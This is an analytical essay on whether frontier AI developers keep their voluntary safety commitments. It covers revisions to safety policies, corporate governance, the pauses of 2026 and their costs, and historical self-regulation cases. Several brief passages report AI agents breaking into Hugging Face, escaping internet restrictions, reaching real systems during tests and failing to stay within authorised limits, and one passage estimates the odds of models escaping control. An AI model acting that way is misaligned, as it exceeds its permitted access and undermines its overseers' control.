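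In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team within a year. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

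### What the companies promised governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They agreed, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to publish reports on what their models could do.

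Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average there was 17%, and eleven scored zero.

A company may score zero only because it disclosed nothing, even if it guards its model weights well. The lack of disclosure still matters in a race, because rivals get little assurance from a promise that nobody can check.

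The commitments companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were stricter on paper. Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below them, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. METR's list showed that several never published one, and many of the frameworks that did appear were thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks between 8% and 35% overall. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 52%.

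The Seoul promise also lets each company choose its own thresholds, so a company about to cross one can move it and still claim to be keeping its word.

### Short tests and late reports

Reporters have twice described OpenAI rushing its safety tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had shortened the final tests of GPT-4o to about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a new model now had days. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

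Automation probably explains part of this. But one of the Financial Times' sources, who had tested GPT-4, recalled that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. Automation doesn't help if testers don't yet know what to look for. The accounts come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom may have had grievances, and neither proves that OpenAI released something it knew was unsafe.

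Late reports are a matter of public record:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. It said the first release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.
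- xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety framework. It released Grok 4 in July, and published both the framework and a report on the model in August.

These lapses caused no known harm, but they suggest that when a safety document isn't ready by the launch date, companies delay the document rather than the launch. California law now requires such reports, so at least this commitment is no longer voluntary.

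### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the model's risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

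The reasoning holds better for some dangers than for others. If one company's model already helps anyone make a biological weapon, attackers can use that model, and strict safeguards at a second company prevent few attacks. With loss of control, each unguarded model adds to the risk. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance per year of escaping its developer's control. If a second company drops its safeguards too, the chance of at least one escape rises from 5% to nearly 10%. Under its own conditions, OpenAI should not loosen its safeguards in that case, but OpenAI itself judges whether those conditions are met.

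Anthropic initially made a firmer commitment. In September 2023 it defined a series of AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. To avoid a race to the bottom, it said in a footnote that rivals' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

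By May 2025, Anthropic had loosened its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little extra risk. The company would have to acknowledge how large the overall risk was and press the American government to act. Anthropic's published lists of changes include no such addition in 2025, so the exception probably dates from the October 2024 rewrite, which would make it older than OpenAI's exception.

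Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional promise altogether. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures, and cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the rest went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

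Anthropic replaced the old promise with two conditional promises to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

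This is close to the best strategy in a stag hunt. But on the public evidence, neither condition holds in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level, and nobody has shown that all frontier developers have contained their risks. So the policy does not require Anthropic to pause for either reason. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

### Telling revision from erosion

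Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version the day it appeared. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he accepts that some people had come to see the old policy as Anthropic binding itself in advance. But he writes that the company could always revise the policy and had "always" warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

That is true of the later versions but a stretch for the first. The closest language in 2023 allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Such an emergency would be much more unusual than a commercial rival having weaker safeguards.

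The broader defence, that a company can change a promise because it has honestly learned from experience, is stronger. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models did little more than chat. Some rules worked badly. One required a round of tests every three months, which left staff little time to improve the tests. The company voluntarily reported that it had finished one round three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. For the highest safety levels, Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the strongest grade of security as "currently not possible". It could have technically kept its promise by defining those levels loosely, but says it preferred to admit the problem.

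An outsider can better tell this kind of learning from erosion by checking whether a company justifies the change by pointing to rivals, whether its changes all loosen the rules, and whether they come just before a rule would start to constrain the company. The table applies these three tests to six changes.

| Change | Cited rivals? | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: tests every six months instead of three | No | Looser | After a round ran three days late |
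| Anthropic, March 2025: no duty to define the next safety level's tests in advance | No | Looser, but with a new danger threshold | Seven weeks before it first used level 3 safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025: may adjust requirements if a rival is careless | Yes | Looser | Three months before it first treated a model as high-risk in biology |
| Anthropic, May 2025: level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | No | Looser | Eight days before it first used level 3 safeguards |
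| Anthropic, February 2026: no unconditional promise to pause | Yes | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Two weeks after it admitted that one threshold was getting hard to rule out |
| Anthropic, April 2026: its Trust can approve outside reviewers | No | Stricter | No obvious deadline |

The timing of the two changes in spring 2025 looks bad. Anthropic had reasons for both, explaining, for instance, that the biological danger came from large numbers of users rather than from the few employees able to steal a model. These reasons may well be right, but a company can't expect outsiders to take its word that a rule is too strict if it concludes this only a week before the rule takes effect.

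Anthropic did then put the level 3 safeguards in place, although it was not certain its model needed them. In February 2026 it judged that its newest model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. It has also met some of its softer targets. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished a system for attacking its own biological safeguards in October, almost three months early. The company grades itself on these goals and calls them "not hard commitments".

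I would not expect a purely cynical company to behave this way, but the promise to pause still fails two of the three tests, whatever any one company's motives.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause as its models were nearing the thresholds, and justified the decision by what rivals might do. Pausing alone may achieve little, so citing rivals isn't a sign of bad faith. But the decision does show that the expectation of competition was enough for Anthropic to abandon the promise, even before keeping it would have been expensive.

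### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute regularly has a panel of independent experts grade AI companies, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* covered nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, and used the American grading scale from A+ to F.

| Area | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 |
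| Governance and accountability | B | 4 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2 |
| Current harms | B− | 2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 |

Anthropic ranked first overall in the 2026 AI Safety Index, with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the December 2025 edition, OpenAI and Anthropic each received a C+, according to a newspaper report carried by Magzter. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C is too small to mean much, since the reviewers and indicators may have changed.

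Companies score best on publishing information, which requires little of them, and worst on preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, where adequate care might mean stopping. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and chose the indicators, so a more optimistic panel might have graded the last row less harshly. But the reviewers also reported that companies had retreated from earlier commitments to pause, a finding that doesn't depend on the panel's standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the four highest-ranked companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as having weakened or dropped such commitments.

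### What a public benefit corporation has to do

A company's legal structure may hold it to its purpose more firmly than policies it can rewrite. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of such a corporation must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people it materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

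The law doesn't set how much weight directors must give each interest. Courts will generally accept the directors' decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that a person of sound judgment could approve. Directors may therefore give up profit for safety, but a court would rarely require them to. One contributor to a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argues that Anthropic's board could fire its chief executive, openly expect this to cost shareholders a great deal of money, and still win in court. The contributor worries that the company's lawyer seemed to believe otherwise, and directors are unlikely to use a power they don't think they have.

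Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares, a stake worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's last private valuation of $965 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Anthropic's listing has therefore made its public purpose far easier to enforce, at least on paper, because a charity could buy enough shares to sue.

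### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A majority of the board can replace the chief executive, so the trustees could in theory appoint directors willing to stop a dangerous release.

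But all seven founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve the Trust. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). If those votes count towards the majority, the founders could dissolve the Trust without anyone else's agreement, though any one of them could block this. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees might ally against the trustees and neutralise them.

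Something similar happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of its controlling non-profit fired Altman. The board had full legal authority and no duty to investors, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had not fired him over a particular safety decision, so this was not a clean test of its public purpose. It did show that a legal right to dismiss someone gives a board little power when the staff can take the company's value elsewhere.

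In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the directors. The reorganisation also removed the limit on investors' returns. Altman had once said the limit was meant to avoid any temptation to "capture value without bound" by deploying something catastrophic. In May 2025 he wrote that it had suited a world with one dominant AGI project but not a world with many, so the reason given was again competition.

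In return, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a requirement that OpenAI's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. They also obtained a provision that lets a committee of the Foundation halt a release. The requirement for directors is stricter than the usual balancing of mission against shareholders' interests, and the attorneys general can enforce it. However, they would first have to learn of a problem, and neither office specialises in AI.

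Critics focused more on a change in the wording of OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the restructuring to the removal of the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, finds that the word was cut in the statement for 2024, which keeps only the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The 2018 charter describes the mission in almost the same words as this version, so the deletion is weaker evidence than the end of the limit on returns.

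### What the stock market adds

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 gave outside investors little formal power, because the founders and the Trust keep control. Pressure is more likely to come through the share price, because Anthropic's 5,300 employees own an estimated $232 billion of its shares, about $44 million each on average, and each founder has more than $20 billion. By the end of the month the company's value had fallen from about $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Even so, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model eleven days after listing, so the pressure has not yet been decisive.

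Anthropic's finances may constrain it more than its shareholders do. In 2023 it promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" in training. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, counts nearly $266 billion in fixed or minimum payments for computing power, more than three years of revenue at the current rate. The company could afford a pause of some months, because it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing and could use chips left idle by the pause to serve customers. A long pause would be harder to afford, because models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its revenue in the September quarter, and many of its customers have no long-term contract to keep them from moving to a rival's newer model.

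## What the pauses of 2026 cost, and whether rivals followed

Leading developers held something back several times in 2026, including when Anthropic delayed its next training run. If there is a race to the top, we would expect rivals to have copied whichever developer slowed down. If competition makes developers less cautious, we would expect rivals to have carried on and taken its customers. If a shared danger restrains them, as in the models of Fudenberg and Koh, we would expect them to have slowed down too, but only if they feared the same disaster and could see that the other developer really had slowed.

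The year is only a rough test of these predictions. The pauses overlapped, and nobody knows what each company would have released without them. Several also came after a company's own safety failures, so they weren't necessarily responses to a rival's pause.

### What each developer held back

| When (2026) | What the developer held back | For how long | Its explanation | What outsiders can check |
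|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | About four months | The model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | That the public could not buy it, but not when it was ready |
| August | OpenAI: training that prepares its newest models for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | Safety concerns after its agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing directly |
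| August | Anthropic: riskier training environments and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Its models had reached real systems during tests | Nothing directly |
| From late September | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent had got past its internet restrictions | Nothing directly |
| October | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | That October passed without a release |
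| From 30 September | Google: wide access to Gemini 4 Argon | At most seven weeks | Access would begin with selected users | Who could use it |
| November to January | Anthropic: the start of its next model's main training run | At least six weeks | Protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment | Nothing directly |
| From 30 November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days per model | Time to examine the model first | Nothing directly |

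Most of this information comes from the companies' own statements. The exception is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal first reported. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some newer models and limited its own staff's use of another.

A developer that withholds a finished model loses sales immediately, but it can still use the model for its own research. If it delays a training run instead, it can keep selling its existing models and loses sales only when the next one arrives late. Withholding Mythos should therefore have reduced Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, whereas any cost of the training delay is unlikely to appear before 2027.

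### What rivals did meanwhile

Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing within nine hours of its publication on 12 September. Hassabis said that the details needed work but "the direction is correct" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

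New models still kept coming out. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. On 30 September Google announced Argon, the first of four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. Carbon and Hydrogen followed, then Neon on 18 November. Neon replaced Argon and was immediately available to developers and paying subscribers. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, but Mowshowitz notes that version 6.2 was out by late November.

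Google's releases are weaker evidence for the pessimists' prediction than they seem, because Google had probably been developing these models since well before September and was trying to recover lost ground. Siegler (2026) had written in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that the company had fallen behind again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follower can race until it catches up without ruining the arrangement, provided that it then slows down. Releasing models quickly also doesn't mean releasing them carelessly. Google says Neon keeps the same protections against severe misuse as Carbon, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Still, outsiders could see no sign that Hassabis's endorsement had slowed Google down.

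Rivals did adopt a narrower kind of restraint. After Anthropic limited Mythos because of its skill at cyberattacks, OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers, and Google planned to offer a cybersecurity version of Neon only to vetted defenders. This may have been a small race to the top, or a response to the government, since by August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Either way, restricting one dangerous ability costs a company fairly little, because it can still sell the rest of the model to everyone.

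OpenAI's training pauses are poor evidence that one company copies another. The August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the September pause came after another agent escaped its restrictions on the 20th. OpenAI seems to have responded more to its own accidents than to anyone's example. This fits the idea that companies hold back when they see more danger, but if rivals face the same danger, an accident at OpenAI should have alarmed Google too.

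Siegler compared that August to the yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He also pointed out that the comparison is flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down, so Google could overtake without breaking any rule.

Nobody can yet say whether rivals will match Anthropic's six-week training delay or its 14-day rule. Investors could have learned of the delay in October, but Amodei announced the rule only on 30 November.

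### Rankings, customers and share prices

Anthropic has kept its place in the rankings. In November its newest model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of every Google and OpenAI model. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* puts Neon third, with 61. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* lists lower scores for Claude Opus 5.5 (59) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol (57), though Opus beat Neon on two programming tests. Neon scored 61 at its highest thinking level, and Artificial Analysis called the improvement over Carbon small.

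The best evidence about the cost of withholding Mythos comes from Vercel, which runs a service that lets software developers switch between companies' models. Anthropic received more than 60% of the money spent through this service every month from December 2025 to July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026). In July it received 65.1% of the money for only 30% of the tokens, so its customers paid about 4.4 times as much per token as other companies' customers. A company that can charge this much can probably afford to keep one model off the market for a while.

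Vercel's figures cover only its own customers and can't show what Anthropic would have earned by selling Mythos from February. Amodei was referring to that loss in October when he wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that the hold had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

A later figure seems to show customers leaving Anthropic. Google's share of the combined spending on the two companies' models at OpenRouter, another service of this kind, was between 20% and 30% for much of October and reached 51.5% on Sunday 29 November. Both figures come from Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026), which draws on OpenRouter's data by way of Yahoo Finance.

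That lead was measured on a single day, a Sunday, which may not be typical of business use. In OpenRouter's ranking for the week to 2 December, Claude Opus 5.5 still processed more tokens than Neon. Large companies may also choose differently. Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic gets 55% of large companies' spending on access to AI models and Google gets 9%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it too has an interest in the result.

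Even if Google's gain lasts, the training delay can't have caused it, because a model due to start training in November would not have been on sale that month. OpenRouter's head of insights attributes the gain mostly to Gemini's performance on complex programming tasks and much less to price, according to 中财网's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026). But the figure suggests how quickly some customers will leave when a rival's model gets better, which matters a great deal for a longer pause.

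Anthropic's revenue also suggests that a short pause mattered less to it and OpenAI than whether customers liked their models. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the quarter before, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He blames several models that users disliked, problems with how one of them retained customers' data, and competition from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did better than Anthropic that quarter even though it had stopped part of its training for two weeks in August.

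The share price is the least useful evidence. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of 30 November, when the delay made headlines. But the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which forces some funds to buy it, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay. The rise added roughly $90 billion to the value of a company worth around $1.3 trillion, and it's hard to believe that investors valued a six-week delay so highly. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay before its shares began trading, so the opening price may already have reflected it.

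### Are the pauses real?

In a September post quoted by Berkowitz, Sacks had written that if the companies didn't slow down by themselves, their proposals would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic could claim to have passed this test, but only if the delay happened.

The blog Tech Trenches is sceptical because only Anthropic can confirm the dates and decide when its safety work is good enough to start. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new products, including two models released ten days before its stock-market debut. The blog also points out that Anthropic has repeatedly issued warnings this year close to a product launch or financing event, though it admits it cannot prove anyone planned this.

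Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, published on 26 October, which said that the company had recently put off training a new frontier model for more than a month. The prospectus warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Five weeks after describing the delay to investors as a risk, the company presented it to the public as an example of responsible conduct.

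This is a fair criticism of the publicity, but it makes the delay more believable. Anthropic disclosed the delay under securities law, where a false statement can be expensive, and at a time when it had most reason to reassure investors. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed. The warning about competitors is weaker evidence, because the prospectus contained about 94 pages of risks and companies tend to list every risk they can think of.

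A genuine pause could have other explanations. Siegler mentions cynics who suspect the companies are short of computing power or want to rein in their spending before selling shares. A company without enough free chips for a training run would lose nothing by calling the wait a safety measure.

Amodei's reply is that the delay was a precaution and not a response to a security incident, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports. He says Anthropic will extend it if the safety work isn't good enough by January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists what the company says it is doing with the time:

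- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.
- It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.
- It is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own.

Moving staff is probably the largest expense, since many of the first group came from teams that make models more capable or run them for customers. Sambad English reports that smaller research projects are continuing, so these staff presumably had other work to do during the delay, which makes moving them more expensive than if they had been idle. OpenAI has not said how much its September pause cost.

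The 14-day rule is harder to call a sacrifice. If a new model made research 1.5 times as fast, two weeks with the old one would set Anthropic back by less than five days. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says an evaluator could judge difficult cases. But Tech Trenches complains that he doesn't say whether anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of them.

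An embedded evaluator with access to the computing records could settle much of this argument by confirming when training began and what each new model was doing in its first two weeks. METR had people inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but they left just before November, when the run had been due to start.

Mowshowitz has a different objection. He accepts that Anthropic will pause a little, but he reads the prospectus as saying that it will limit its pace only if the whole industry does, apart from admitting evaluators. By his account, the company also tells investors that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A six-week delay wouldn't change that plan.

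### What a longer pause would cost

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, says that a company recovers much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and prices fall (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each week of delay shortens that period, so even short delays worry developers.

Suppose a model released without delay would be on sale for 26 weeks before rivals matched it, and that delaying it would not change the date they did so. A six-week delay would then use up 23% of that period, and a four-month delay like the one for Mythos would use up about 65%. After a six-month delay, rivals would already have matched the model when it went on sale. If every developer had to wait equally long, the company would keep the full 26 weeks and earn the money later.

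A pause twice as long could also cost more than twice as much. For the first few weeks, a company loses only the extra revenue a new model would bring. Once rivals have something clearly better, it also starts to lose existing customers, and judging by the OpenRouter data, many of them could leave within about a month. Anthropic would be particularly exposed because it earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

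The evidence so far is that rich companies at the front of the field can pause for weeks, and that one with a lead of several months can keep a model off the market for about four months. There is little evidence about developers that are behind or short of money. Amodei thinks an extra year of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but that would be nearly nine times as long as Anthropic's current delay, and no frontier developer has tried anything like it.

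## When earlier technologies were held back, what made it work?

The AI pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or months, too short a time to show whether restraint can last for years. Efforts to hold back earlier technologies have longer records, including some clear failures. To compare them, we need to know who held back, what any of them could have gained by going ahead, whether the others would have noticed, and how they could have responded.

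### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species into what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford had combined genes from a monkey virus with genes from a bacterium. A colleague worried that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and infect laboratory workers. Berg put the work on hold, and in July 1974 he and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the experiments as giving bacteria types of resistance they did not already have, and linking animal virus genes to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria.

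According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists objected to it. It lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California decided that the research should go ahead under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued those rules in 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria, in some cases so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

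A biologist who broke the moratorium stood to gain little except an earlier publication, which would have revealed the breach. Once the rules were in place, the NIH could also withhold money from anyone who ignored them. It funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, so it had a lot of power even though Congress never passed a law on it.

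Commercial pressure was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech, the first company built on it, was founded in 1976. In 1977, a University of California, San Francisco team competing with Harvard to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public learned of the breach only months later, from the journal *Science*. Berg doubts that the Asilomar model would work as well for newer disputes, partly because economic self-interest often affects them.

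We also can't learn from the moratorium whether restraint prevents disasters, because this technology turned out to be safe. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health.

Biologists tried much the same approach with CRISPR, a tool that made editing genes far easier. *Trust in Science* describes a similar sequence of informal discussions, a published call for a ban and a larger conference. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to edit embryos that would become children until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos.

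He had worked largely in secret, using forged ethics documents, and several American scientists who knew of his plans did not make them public. Like a biologist in 1974, he could become famous only by announcing what he had done, but by then it was too late to stop him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The sentence may deter others, but before 2018 a scientist in his position could easily have expected praise.

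### Why nuclear operators did better than chemical companies

The nuclear and chemical industries each decided to police itself after a serious accident. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends each plant a team of about 20 people, including experienced staff from other utilities. The team spends two weeks there and several more preparing and writing up its findings. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that INPO was evaluating each plant about every 17 months, though it had no legal authority over any of them.

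Utilities accepted this because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. American law also makes every reactor owner help pay for a large accident at any one of them. Jack Devanney, a blogger with strong views on nuclear regulation, thinks this liability frightened the industry into creating INPO. He also claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. GAO found that INPO gave its reports to a utility-owned insurer, which covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement power. According to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, INPO's ratings affect insurance, and the industry gave INPO more authority after some members challenged it in its first five years.

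A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backed this system with its power to fine or close plants. INPO twice passed its own assessment to the NRC, which led to a shutdown in one case. The NRC's inspectors could read INPO's reports but were not supposed to keep them or base regulatory action on them, and the public could not see them. INPO argued that publicity would make plants defensive and less candid. But this confidentiality meant that the public sometimes heard nothing about a safety problem. GAO found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC had issued no public notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

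It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made American reactors, because every utility joined and the NRC tightened its own rules at the same time. No American reactor has melted down since. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

The chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in response to the 1984 leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The American version began in 1989. Members of the industry's trade association had to follow more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. The association, whose approach one of its directors called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never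 expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They used public records of toxic emissions from 3,606 American plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same industry.

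The companies that joined were already dirtier than average, and over the next six years they improved more slowly than those that stayed out. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically clear, though that comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safest conclusion is that membership brought no measurable benefit. Total emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so anyone who watched only the members could easily have thought the programme was a success.

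King and Lenox think some companies joined for the reputation and then made less effort. The industry had started the programme to repair its reputation, which a trade association can do by changing what people believe about its members without changing how they behave. The association's leaders also had limited power to punish anyone, partly because of the same competition law that AI companies worry about. By 2002 the association had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

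The comparison with INPO suggests that the chemical industry needed outside power to make self-regulation work, but the two industries also differed in other ways. King and Lenox note that there were fewer nuclear companies and that regulation reduced competition between them. In 1985, a utility that spent less on safety could rarely use the savings to take another utility's customers, whereas a chemical company could use them to take a competitor's.

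### Treaties and what each side could see

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that individual scientists organised Asilomar, while states negotiated the convention. Governments that joined promised not to develop or keep biological weapons. The United States had already abandoned its own, the decision that gave Bill Joy some hope.

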